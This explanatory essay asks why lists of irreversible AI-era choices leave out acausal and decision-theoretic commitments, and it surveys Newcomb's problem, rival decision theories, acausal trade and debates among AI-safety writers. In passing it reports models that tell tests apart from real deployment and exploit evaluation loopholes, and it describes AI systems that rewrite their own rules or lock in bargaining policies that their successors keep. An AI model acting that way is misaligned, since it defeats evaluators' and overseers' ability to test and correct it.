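# Why lists of irreversible AI-era choices leave out acausal and decision-theoretic commitments

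## What these commitments are and how one could be irreversible

Advanced AI may force choices on humanity that nobody can later take back. Several writers have published lists of AI developments they consider both consequential and hard to reverse. The entries usually concern who holds power, which values AI systems keep and who owns the resources of space. These writers all worry about lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change for a very long time.

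Most of these inventories leave out decision-theoretic commitments, including those about how to deal with agents one can never meet or signal. Such a commitment is a binding choice of decision rule or bargaining policy that an agent makes for itself or builds into a successor. For example, developers might bind an AI system that manages a large part of a civilisation's resources to a fixed policy toward agents it can model but never contact, such as a civilisation too far away for any signal to arrive. The policy might be to spend a thousandth of those resources on whatever such agents value, in the expectation that they do likewise. It might instead be to refuse all such arrangements, or to give in to certain threats. If the policy is a mistake, those agents can never object to it, and the system may have no way to drop it.

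Lists of irreversible AI-era choices leave out such commitments. Why they do, and whether the omission is justified, depends partly on a long dispute in philosophy about what makes a choice rational.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for this dispute is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb formulated and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The contents can no longer change. In the version that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) discusses,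 the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

Suppose the agent treats her own choice as evidence about the forecast. If she takes only the opaque box, there is a 99% chance that it is full, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, the chance that it is full is 1%, so she can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, which is one-ninetieth as much.

Now suppose she considers only what her choice can cause. If the opaque box is full, she gets $1,001,000 by two-boxing and $1,000,000 by one-boxing. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 by two-boxing and nothing by one-boxing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either case, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing.

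The 99% figure matters less than it seems to. Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both choices. On the evidential reckoning, one-boxing is better when

*p* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000 + *p* × 1,000,

which simplifies to *p* > 0.5005. *The Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives the same threshold of 50.05%. Put differently, the choice has to shift the probability of a full box by more than $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. Where the prize is large compared with the cost, an agent who counts evidence will act on a very faint correlation between her choice and someone else's. Anyone who wants to dismiss cooperation with distant agents therefore needs more than the observation that they probably resemble us only a little.

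The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that one-boxing is irrational however well one-boxers do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems do reward irrationality. For example, a predictor could reward people for always picking the alphabetically first option, but nobody would adopt that rule as a result. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds only to which decision the agent makes, not to how she reaches it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. In his critique *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces the disagreement to Yudkowsky and Soares's standard of rationality, under which a pattern of behaviour is rational to the extent that it is good for the agent. A two-boxer can agree with them about the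 payoffs and still reject that standard, so more careful calculation of the payoffs has not settled the dispute.

### Four decision theories

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that is the best news, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. She compares E[*V* | act = *a*], the expected value of *V* given that she performs *a*, for each available act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. She compares E[*V* | do(act = *a*)], where "do" stands for an intervention. In her model of the world, she sets the act to *a*, updates whatever is causally downstream, and leaves everything else unchanged. The forecast is upstream of her act, so it doesn't change, and she two-boxes.

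EDT gives a bad answer in another problem. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the standard formulation, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining cannot protect her. Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in this one. An FDT agent regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. She reasons that if the output were different, anything that computes the same function or contains an accurate model of it would change too. That includes Newcomb's predictor, which has such a model, but not the lesion. FDT's formula resembles the one in causal decision theory, except that it intervenes on the function's output instead of the physical act.

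Their analogy is two working calculators on different sides of the universe. Both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither influences the other. The theory's inventors acknowledge that nobody has a general method for finding out which things in the world depend on a function's output in this way, so anyone using the theory has to supply that information.

FDT differs from both older theories in a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers her a lift in exchange for $1,000, payable in the city. CDT and EDT agents would see nothing to gain by paying once they got there. The driver foresees this and leaves them behind, at a loss to them equivalent to $1,000,000. An FDT agent would pay, so she gets the lift.

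Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent following UDT chooses a whole policy at once. The Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* page describes the best policy as the mapping from observations to actions that does best across a probability distribution over world-histories. More generally, an updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before certain information arrived, even when that information now favours another act.

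Dai illustrates the idea with counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays out $10,000, but only to an agent who would have handed over the $100 on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. A policy of paying leaves her with nothing on heads and, if Omega predicts perfectly, $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves her with $100 either way. The updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing the coin land heads, when paying seems only to lose her $100. Paying remains the better policy with an imperfect Omega, as long as it raises her chance of getting the $10,000 on tails by more than one percentage point.

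Dai offered this as unfinished work. He left open how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not worked out, and described his treatment of that question as a temporary placeholder. He also listed how to translate human preferences into formal ones as an open problem. An engineer who permanently built the 2009 version into a powerful system would also build in the placeholder.

### The standard and what the agent runs

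A decision theory is a standard of good choice. A decision procedure is whatever an agent runs when it chooses, such as a habit, a rule of thumb or a piece of code. People who disagree about the standard can agree about the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal decision theorist may think a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, and still think it irrational to one-box when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about an agent who follows causal decision theory and is offered two binding commitments in advance. She readily accepts the commitment to one-box, because it causes the predictor to fill the box, but rejects the commitment not to smoke, because it would do nothing for her health. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA)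 Forum, goes further and treats the hard cases as a matter of cooperating with one's past self, which it considers entirely outside decision theory.

The standard helps determine which procedure AI systems write for themselves. CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay when they face a counterfactual mugging, but they would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. An AI system with this inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page calls such self-modification inherently risky.

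Yudkowsky and Soares note that, by its own standards, a CDT agent should stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. The rewrite would therefore produce a hybrid rather than an FDT agent. The hybrid would take account of predictions that its new design can still influence and disregard those made before the rewrite. The theory an AI system starts with may therefore permanently affect its decisions, even if the system later abandons that theory.

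### Trading with someone out of reach

In acausal trade, agents who cannot communicate accommodate each other, each acting on its model of the other. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* page gives the example of agents outside each other's light cones, so far apart that light cannot pass between them. Such agents cannot count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, so each has to rely on the other's ability to predict it.

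In a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms and choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that each twin faces a Newcomb problem, with the other twin's act in place of the opaque box. CDT agents defect and receive $1,000 each, while EDT and FDT agents cooperate and receive $1,000,000 each.

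Trade extends this to agents who want different things. Suppose civilisations A and B each have a project, and each can give up one unit of its own project to add ten units to the other's. If both do this, each project gains nine units overall.

1. A builds a model of B: what B values, what B can do, how B chooses.
2. A uses the model to predict B's policy, and in particular whether B's help depends on what B expects of A.
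3. A acts on the prediction, and gives up its unit only if it expects B's help to depend on its doing so. B goes through the same steps about A.

If both models are accurate, each side ends up nine units ahead. Most of the difficulty is in the second step. A has no reason to give up a unit if B would help regardless, and loses it for nothing if B would never help. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), relies on resemblance instead of detailed prediction. An agent acts to further distant agents' values because its own choice is evidence that similar agents choose the same way.

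Under causal decision theory (CDT), the exchange makes no sense. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist has a reason to become a one-boxer in advance, because the disposition would cause a favourable forecast, so the rival camps can agree on preparing that way. This agreement is not available when the partners are truly out of reach, since nothing that A does or becomes can cause anything at B. Acausal trade therefore depends more heavily on the theoretical dispute than Newcomb's problem does.

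### Three routes to irreversibility

An agent can commit itself by removing its own ability to choose otherwise. A company can sign a contract with a ruinous penalty clause, a state can hand retaliation over to an automatic mechanism, and an AI system can delete the code that would let it reconsider. These binding devices belong to ordinary bargaining between parties who can see each other, where people concede more to someone who cannot back down. When each party gains by binding itself first, several may hastily make incompatible commitments, a situation known as a commitment race. Some devices are harder to undo than others. Two companies can tear up a contract if both wish to, but deleted code stays deleted unless somebody kept a copy and has the authority to restore it.

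A rule can also persist because an agent builds it into successors that preserve it. Each generation of an AI system may help design the next, and it will judge proposed changes by the rule it already has. If replacing the rule counts as a loss under that same rule, the rule will survive every such review. This can happen without any acausal reasoning. Founders of states and charities do something comparable when they entrench a clause in a constitution or charter, though later judges and trustees can reinterpret a clause in ways that a faithful copy of a program does not allow.

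Successors may inherit a narrow rule rather than a considered philosophy. A commenter on Dai's post imagines two people who each design an AI system. The systems will meet once in a prisoner's dilemma, with their source code hidden from each other, and each designer will receive his own system's score. The commenter reasons that if defection is rational for the designers, they should program their systems to defect, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise cooperative algorithm. A system that preserves its own rules could keep that exception after the game is over.

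The last way a commitment could be irreversible is through other agents' predictions of it. Newcomb's predictor and Parfit's driver have already acted on their predictions and left, so the agent can't change their response even if she can still easily change her policy. An accurate predictor will also have foreseen any change of mind, so the relevant policy includes the agent's readiness to revise it. In this sense, a civilisation that commits itself to nothing and plans to think for a million years already has a policy. If acausal trade is possible, distant agents may already have responded to that policy.

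Ordinary life has a milder form of the same thing. A supplier might build a factory because she expects a customer's orders, and a bank might set a loan's interest rate based on its forecast of default. Both have already committed money based on a prediction. But the customer can warn the supplier, pay compensation or renegotiate, and the bank will see whether its forecast was right. Agents with no channel between them can do none of this. Acausal commitments bind in the same way as ordinary ones, but they are distinctive because the agents have no means of repair and no sign that repair is needed.

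### Reasons for leaving them out

An author might omit such commitments for at least eight reasons, and each would justify the omission only if something further were true.

| Reason | What the author would be thinking | When it would justify the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative status | Nobody knows whether such agents exist or can predict us | The chance of any effect is too small to compete with the other entries |
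| Contested decision theory | Acausal trade makes sense only under theories that many philosophers reject | A mistaken commitment would be harmless if those theories are false |
| Fanaticism | The case needs the principle that a tiny chance of a large enough value outweighs any certain modest value | The principle is wrong and the chance really is tiny |
| Illegibility | Company leaders and policymakers could not easily recognise or understand the problem | The list serves only to move those readers |
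| Reputation | Readers would take the other entries less seriously | The lost credibility costs more than the entry could gain |
| Deferral | Later and wiser decision-makers, human or AI, can settle it | Nothing closes off their options in the meantime |
| Scope | The list is about something else, such as legislation | The stated scope excludes the subject |
| Danger | Thinking about the subject could do harm, for instance by inviting threats | A mention adds more danger than it helps to prevent |

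The charge of speculation is fair as far as it goes. Even the EA Forum's *Acausal trade* page, on a site whose users take the idea seriously, defines it as a speculative form of cooperation. *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, a LessWrong post, argues that people vote or recycle because they see their choice as linked to the choices of others who think as they do. Commenters objected that vote counts are public, so turnout influences later voters causally, and that "what if everyone thought that way?" is usually a rationalisation of something people would do anyway. The post's own counterexample supports the commenters, since the same reasoning would justify paying extra taxes, which almost nobody does. Recycling is a better example, because one household rarely learns what the others do. But none of the post's examples involves a partner that no signal could reach, so they are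 little evidence of whether trade with such partners is possible.

Disagreement about decision theory is a weaker reason to leave these commitments off lists than it first appears. If causal decision theory (CDT) is correct, an AI system that binds itself to spend a thousandth of its resources on distant strangers gets nothing in return for as long as the binding holds. The commitment benefits the system only if CDT is wrong, but it uses up the resources either way. Someone who is convinced that acausal trade is nonsense therefore still has a reason to want the choice on a list, so that nobody makes it.

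An author's silence on a subject is usually weak evidence of the reason for it, because nearly every reason in the table would lead to the same silence. Suppose a reader considers it equally likely that the author thinks the subject too speculative or that the author thinks it important and fears ridicule. Suppose also that the first kind of author would omit it 90% of the time, and the second kind 80% of the time. Finding no mention of it then moves the odds only from 50–50 to about 53–47. The author may also never have thought of the subject, or may have meant to cover it under a broader heading such as value lock-in. An explicit statement of scope is much better evidence, and so is a discussion of acausal trade by the same author elsewhere, which at least rules out ignorance.

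A documented reason for leaving these commitments off a list doesn't settle whether leaving them off was right. An author may admit to omitting them for fear of ridicule, which fully explains the omission but has no bearing on how much is at stake. Another may simply have forgotten them while compiling a list for legislators who could do nothing about them. That omission was sound, even though the author didn't have the legislators' lack of power in mind.

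## Lists for governments and funders: legibility and reputation

Governments already have an official list of AI risks. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, world leaders called for a body of evidence to inform decisions about general-purpose AI, systems that can perform many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of the resulting report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The UK government commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The report is meant to inform policymakers and makes no policy recommendations.

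The headings cover eight risks. Four fall under malicious use: AI-generated content in crimes such as fraud and blackmail, manipulation of people's beliefs, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Unreliable systems and loss of control fall under malfunctions. The other two are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Neither the headings nor the executive summary mentions decision theory or dealings with agents beyond causal contact.

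This isn't strictly a list of irreversible choices, since a country can recover from a bad labour market. Loss of control comes closest to being irreversible, because Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

The report's scope explains part of the omission. This edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. Dropping privacy doesn't show that the writers consider it unimportant, and their silence about acausal trade is equally weak evidence of what they think of it. But a binding commitment by an advanced AI system would also arise at the frontier, so the scope alone doesn't exclude the subject, and the standard of evidence is a bigger obstacle.

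Bengio and colleagues accept several kinds of evidence. They have robust empirical findings for harms from AI-generated media. For risks from future capabilities, they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis, so a subject whose literature is mostly theory could still qualify. They included loss of control even though they judged, in February 2026, that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause it. But they could point to observable warning signs, such as models that distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

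A decision-theoretic entry could meet that standard if it concerned AI systems that deal with each other. Researchers could give a model Newcomb's problem thousands of times and record its choices. They could also have two systems bargain and count how often both commit to incompatible demands. Policymakers would recognise the harm, because it would look like a failed negotiation or worse.

An acausal entry would be much harder to justify. A laboratory can test whether a model would give up resources for distant strangers, but not whether those strangers exist or do anything in return. Whether the sacrifice is a mistake also depends partly on which decision theory is correct, and no experiment can settle that.

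The International AI Safety Report is written for policymakers who face what it calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Waiting does produce data about loss of control, but it produces none about acausal commitments, because nobody will ever observe how distant agents responded. An evidence-based report for governments therefore has a good reason to leave these commitments out, and that reason will apply to every future edition. If these commitments do matter, another kind of list will have to include them.

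### Dai's argument about problems that leaders cannot see

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has a general explanation of how decision-makers come to overlook important subjects. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can recognise and understand it, and are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow its deployment, while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow deployment without a solution. He grants that legibility is a matter of degree.

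Dai gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the argument works. Let *t*ᵢ be the date at which researchers solve problem *i*, and suppose that leaders deploy as soon as every problem they can see has a solution. The deployment date is then

*D* = max *t*ᵢ, taken over the legible problems,

and a solution to an illegible problem *j* arrives in time only if *t*ⱼ ≤ *D*.

Suppose researchers will solve one legible problem in year 6, another in year 10, and an illegible problem in year 15. Leaders deploy in year 10, five years too early. If a breakthrough lets researchers solve the second legible problem in year 7, leaders deploy then, eight years too early. If instead somebody gets leaders to see the illegible problem, they wait until year 15.

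Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for anyone worried about existential catastrophe, much like work that makes AI more capable. He also concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He adds that problems that are illegible to leaders are often illegible to researchers and funders too, who therefore neglect them.

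The first conclusion is too broad even on his own assumptions, because only work on the last legible problem to be solved brings deployment forward. In the example, solving the other legible problem in year 4 instead of year 6 doesn't change the deployment date, since leaders are still waiting for the slower solution.

The post grew partly out of frustration with how little the field wanted this kind of work. On the EA Forum, Dai had urged philosophers to make problems in AI safety more legible to researchers, decision-makers and the public, because he thought attacking the problems directly was very hard and probably not the best use of their time. He described his post as partly a response to another user's view that people in the field had little desire for such work. That user thought they probably wouldn't use it to inform deployment unless its author also put a lot of effort into meeting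 and convincing the right people.

One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* distinguished four sources of illegibility. A problem may affect only future systems, take many steps to explain, be invisible to people with a mistaken assumption about current systems, or be emotionally or politically inconvenient. Acausal commitments fit the first two descriptions. They matter for future systems, since no current chatbot manages a civilisation's resources, and a policymaker would have to learn about Newcomb's problem and much else to understand them. A policymaker who considers only what an act can cause will also see no opportunity for trade, but this fits the third description only if causal decision theory is mistaken. The fourth source, inconvenience, has more to do with reputation than with understanding.

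### Would leaders wait, and does obscurity mean unimportance?

Dai's argument depends on leaders actually waiting. One commenter called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it, noting that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which the company's chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if they knew it had a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. Someone else replied that the releases so far weren't very dangerous. If so, they are weak evidence of what leaders would do with a very dangerous system.

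Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Leaders understood this problem very well, and it changed what the companies released but did not stop the release.

Dai responded by suggesting a narrower claim, about problems that are actually likely to hold up deployment rather than "legible" ones. He concluded that work on those problems still has low or negative value. His warning survives this change, but the remedy he proposed becomes weaker. If leaders can understand a problem and deploy anyway, explaining decision theory to them is no longer almost as good as solving it, because they would also have to care enough to wait. His own examples of problems that would hold up deployment involve direct threats to people. He thinks most companies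 would hold back a model that expressed a desire for human extinction or helped terrorists build bioweapons on demand. It is hard to imagine a company delaying a product because of its policy toward civilisations nobody can contact, even if the problem were explained clearly.

The commenter who doubted the halt assumption also suggested that legibility might track importance fairly well. In that case, the post would draw scarce talent from urgent problems into "fruitless navel-gazing". The commenter supported publishing lists of neglected problems but suspected that many entries were neglected for good reason.

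In reply, Dai linked to an earlier list of philosophical problems. He also cited a philosopher's remark that AI researchers had little appetite for such work, which he took as a sign of illegibility. But researchers would have just as little appetite for a problem they understood and considered unimportant, so the remark doesn't favor either explanation.

A historical test would be more informative. The sceptic asked for problems that had once seemed obscure and now seem obviously important. Dai later wrote that some of his own problems had become more legible over time, but did not name them. Even a good list of successes would be a biased sample, because people remember obscure problems that became important and forget the ones that never did.

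For most risks, legibility and importance tend to go together because damage attracts attention, as it did with fraud and cyberattacks. An acausal mistake does no visible damage, so it can't attract attention this way. Obscurity is therefore weaker evidence of unimportance here than for most other risks. It isn't evidence of importance either, since an unimportant subject would also do no visible damage.

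Another objection was that plenty of legible work doesn't affect when companies deploy. Dai had been trying to understand why he felt bad on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter argued that Anthropic would be extremely unlikely to slow down because it had a poor specification for how its models should behave, so without Carlsmith's help the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. A developer could include a policy on binding commitments in such a document. A few employees might then reduce the risk of a bad commitment even if no leader or minister had the subject on a list.

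A developer can also settle the matter by accident. One commenter worried less about deployment dates than about work on visible problems making hidden ones worse. The main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer answers that keep promises at any cost, or that never give in to threats, a model could acquire something like a bargaining policy that nobody chose. We don't know whether such a habit would survive into more capable successors, but a laboratory could study it.

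### Dai's own list

Dai's post originally contained no examples of illegible problems. When a reader asked for one, he replied that most people wouldn't understand it or would dismiss it as not a real problem, which could distract from his general argument. So at least one author has said that he left such subjects out because of how readers would react, not because he doubted the subjects themselves. Several readers were dissatisfied, and one thought it better to give examples that people dismiss than to give none and have people dismiss the argument.

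Within days he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list of 25 entries in four groups: philosophical problems, problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas, dangers that arise between human nature and AI design, and strategy. Four of the entries concern decision theory or agents out of reach:

- "Decision theory" is the second of the philosophical problems.
- "Beyond astronomical waste (possibility of influencing vastly larger universes beyond our own)" comes next. If no signal can pass between universes, much of that influence would have to come from something like acausal trade.
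- "Interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty" is about agents who negotiate before they have worked out all the relevant mathematics.
- "UDT" appears among the specific ideas with problems. It stands for Dai's own updateless decision theory.

The list is mostly headings with links to older posts. Dai doesn't rank the entries, give probabilities or say which of them involve something irreversible. He calls it a partial guide to problems that "may need to be further legibilized", especially beyond the forums where he writes. Readers have to look elsewhere for an argument that decision theory should compete for attention with, say, the way power corrupts people.

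Dai names AI researchers, funders, company leaders, policymakers, the general public and future AI advisers as the list's intended audience. Illegibility might justify omitting a subject from a briefing for ministers, but not from a list that is also for researchers, who could follow the subject with some effort.

One commenter tried to dismiss the entry on bargaining. Suppose two AI systems are dividing up space, and one asks the other for part of this universe in exchange for part of a universe in which the millionth digit of π is even. This resembles counterfactual mugging, with a mathematical fact in place of the coin. The second system can calculate the digit, find that it is odd, and conclude that there is nothing to bargain over because no such universe exists.

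The request is harder to handle when the digit is further out. The commenter roughly guesses that calculating digit 10⁴³ would take at least about 10⁴³ operations. The systems could leave the disputed region untouched until someone calculated the digit, but they might prefer to use the computing power for their own goals. If the digit is so remote that neither system could ever check it, both might put the chance at about one half and split the region.

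The commenter suggests that two AI systems that meet could easily examine each other's inner workings and so learn each other's values and earlier commitments. They may be able to, but this would not help agents who never meet, and it would come too late if either system had already bound itself. The commenter also admitted to not understanding how one system could influence the other universe at all, so this part of the subject was illegible even to a reader willing to work through the arithmetic of digits of π.

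Dai felt some hopelessness about making all 25 entries legible to the people who matter. He suggested that it might be more effective to convince decision-makers that there are probably important safety problems they cannot see, and that decisions based only on the visible ones are therefore very risky. An inventory that followed this suggestion would have a single entry for unseen problems instead of a separate one for decision theory. That entry would be far easier to explain, but it would give developers no specific reason to avoid a binding bargaining policy, and anyone who wanted to delay anything could cite it.

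He also hoped that future AI advisers might understand the problems even if people do not. He said this depends on whether AI becomes competent at philosophy, which he considers another largely illegible problem. A commenter wasn't sure that anyone could improve AI's philosophical ability relative to its other abilities, because the skills good philosophy needs, such as precise reasoning and noticing one's own confusion, also make a system more capable in general.

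Dai also discussed these ideas with Fin Moorhouse on the podcast of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In its summary, Forethought describes illegible problems as crucially important issues that "aren't on almost anyone's radar". Other topics in the summary include whether metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress, has to come before people can trust AI on questions about the long-run future, and whether frontier AI's wisdom will lag behind its skill in coding and science.

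Forethought's summary of the conversation mentions decision theory in describing Dai's career but doesn't list it as a topic, though it may have come up under one of the listed topics. Two members of the writing group for the International AI Safety Report, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also work at Forethought, so at least some contributors to the governments' list have colleagues who know of Dai's work.

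### When raising a subject costs credibility

A reader can understand a subject and still think less of whoever raises it, in which case a clearer explanation won't help and may make things worse. Acausal trade has a bad name partly because of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. Dai's post on legibility drew a mild version of this reaction even though it didn't mention acausal trade. The sceptic who identified the halt assumption plainly understood the argument, but admitted that a cynical inner voice had responded, "Navel-gazers think it's essential to navel-gaze."

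First-hand statements from funders would be better evidence that reputation keeps such subjects off lists. The most relevant ones concern Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which makes grants through its partner Open Philanthropy. In 2024 it announced that it would leave a handful of smaller causes, which accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not expand into new ones in the near term. Good Ventures said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt more committed to and had the time and energy to engage with.

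A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures*, an EA Forum post about the announcement, listed the affected areas they knew of: wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally). The list did not include decision theory or acausal cooperation.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, guessed in the same discussion that lack of time was a euphemism. He suspected that Tuna and Moskovitz had strong opinions about work that might harm their reputation or that was "weird" in a way that caused problems for them. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, though he thought such work also caused problems for the effective altruism movement and its brand. He said that digital minds work encourages people to think that concern about AI safety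 is all about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. He later took back what he had affirmed in this comment because he felt that readers had universally misunderstood it.

If that explanation was right for digital minds, it could easily apply to acausal trade, which sounds at least as much like science fiction and might distract from more ordinary concerns about AI. But the evidence that reputation keeps acausal commitments off lists is thin, because this is an inference from a different subject, based on a comment that its author partly withdrew.

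Moskovitz also gave reasons that had little to do with embarrassment. He said that his energy was finite and that every cause he funded took some of it. He wasn't convinced that insect welfare deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs, and wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over. One commenter thought people were making too much of public relations, and that Moskovitz just didn't want to be responsible for work he didn't endorse. A funder like this might decline to support acausal research because he would have to defend something he had no firm opinion about, even if he never considered the risk of ridicule.

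A funder's concerns can affect subjects that it never mentions. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended and would try to mitigate. Researchers who depend on a large donor might drop an odd entry from a list after seeing what happened to work on digital minds, even if the donor had said nothing about decision theory. A lack of statements about acausal topics is therefore weak evidence either way.

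People in the discussion disagreed about whether unusual subjects do much reputational damage. One commenter observed that most of the previous year's bad press about effective altruism had concerned areas that would keep their funding. Moskovitz expected plenty of negative attention to continue, but said he came from the "less is less" school of public relations. Habryka argued that the weirder work had attracted much of the movement's other funding, so dropping it would lose some support as well as preserve some. Neither side offered a measurement, and anyone who leaves an entry off a list to protect the other entries is making a similar guess about how readers will react.

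Good Ventures has since become open to funding work on digital minds again. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced the change in October 2025. He said the foundation would also consider recommendations in a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism, case by case. Macrostrategy is the study of what most affects humanity's long-run future, so a proposal on acausal commitments might fit there, though Berger didn't mention one. He did not consider the change a huge one, because Open Philanthropy increasingly works with other donors. Still, it shows that a major funder can decide a subject is too awkward to support and reopen to it less than two years later.

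Individual researchers have given reasons for their silence on related subjects. Under the LessWrong post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a commenter who cares about many of Dai's concerns explained why they seldom discuss them. Their first reason was about the concept rather than embarrassment: metaphilosophy is so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up doing it. Dai has described something closer to a reputational barrier. He believes that morality is largely a status game, and that people generally ignore this because talking about status is bad for their own status. His example concerns morality, but an author who feared ridicule for discussing acausal trade would have a similar incentive to keep quiet.

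Even serious harm to reputation would justify leaving an entry off only the lists where it causes that harm. Dai first published an argument that didn't need strange examples, then put the examples in a separate post for readers who wanted them. Someone writing a report for ministers could likewise leave out acausal commitments and cover them in a separate technical paper. The ministers would lose nothing they could have used, and developers who might build such a commitment into an AI system could still read about it.

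## Chi Nguyen's list: acausal cooperation and its disputed decision theory

Chi Nguyen's *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (Nguyen 2024), posted on the EA Forum that March, lists work that people could do besides keeping AI under human control, including work on acausal cooperation. She considers every entry plausibly very important and time-sensitive, meaning that humanity has to get it right by the time it develops advanced AI. She says her worldview includes taking "extremely speculative things like acausal cooperation very seriously".

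Nguyen accepts the most common criticism of acausal cooperation but includes it in her list anyway. Dai at first withheld his examples because he expected readers to dismiss them. Nguyen had less reason to expect that, since she was posting on a forum whose users already knew the idea. She also described the list as a quick distillation of years of conversations, not as rigorous research or expert consensus.

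| Entry | The work | Where acausal matters come in |
|---|---|---|
| Wiser humanity and wiser AI systems | Preparing AI for high-stakes philosophy, protecting public reasoning, knowing when not to learn something, improving decision theory | Central to the last two, and an example in the first |
| Compatibility with other intelligent life | Giving AI "unfussy" preferences, which others can easily satisfy | One of the reasons for wanting this |
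| Safe Pareto improvements | Changing how AI bargains so that nobody ends up worse off than before | AI systems elsewhere in the universe could use them too |
| AI personality | Selecting against traits such as spite | None given |
| Harm from training methods | Preventing near misses, such as a goal with its sign reversed, and treating AI systems well | Distant agents may care how we treat AI systems |
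| Human malevolence | Helping people to spot sadistic or psychopathic individuals who might misuse AI | None given |

Without acausal cooperation, Nguyen's list would lose parts of its first entry and some of the case for two or three others, but most of it would remain.

The five people Nguyen thanks for comments include Caspar Oesterheld, who introduced evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and Anthony DiGiovanni, who later published his own list. Some of the lists that include acausal commitments therefore come from people who read each other's drafts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

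### From a donation game to distant civilisations

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) begins with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply "C" or "D" without talking to each other. Each C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while each D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each player cares only about her own payoff. If everyone sends C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. If everyone sends D, each gets $5. Yet whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D.

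If the other 19 are exact copies of her, this is the twins' prisoner's dilemma with more players, and she is effectively choosing between $38 and $5. If they merely think like her, the correlation is weaker, but her reply is still some evidence about theirs.

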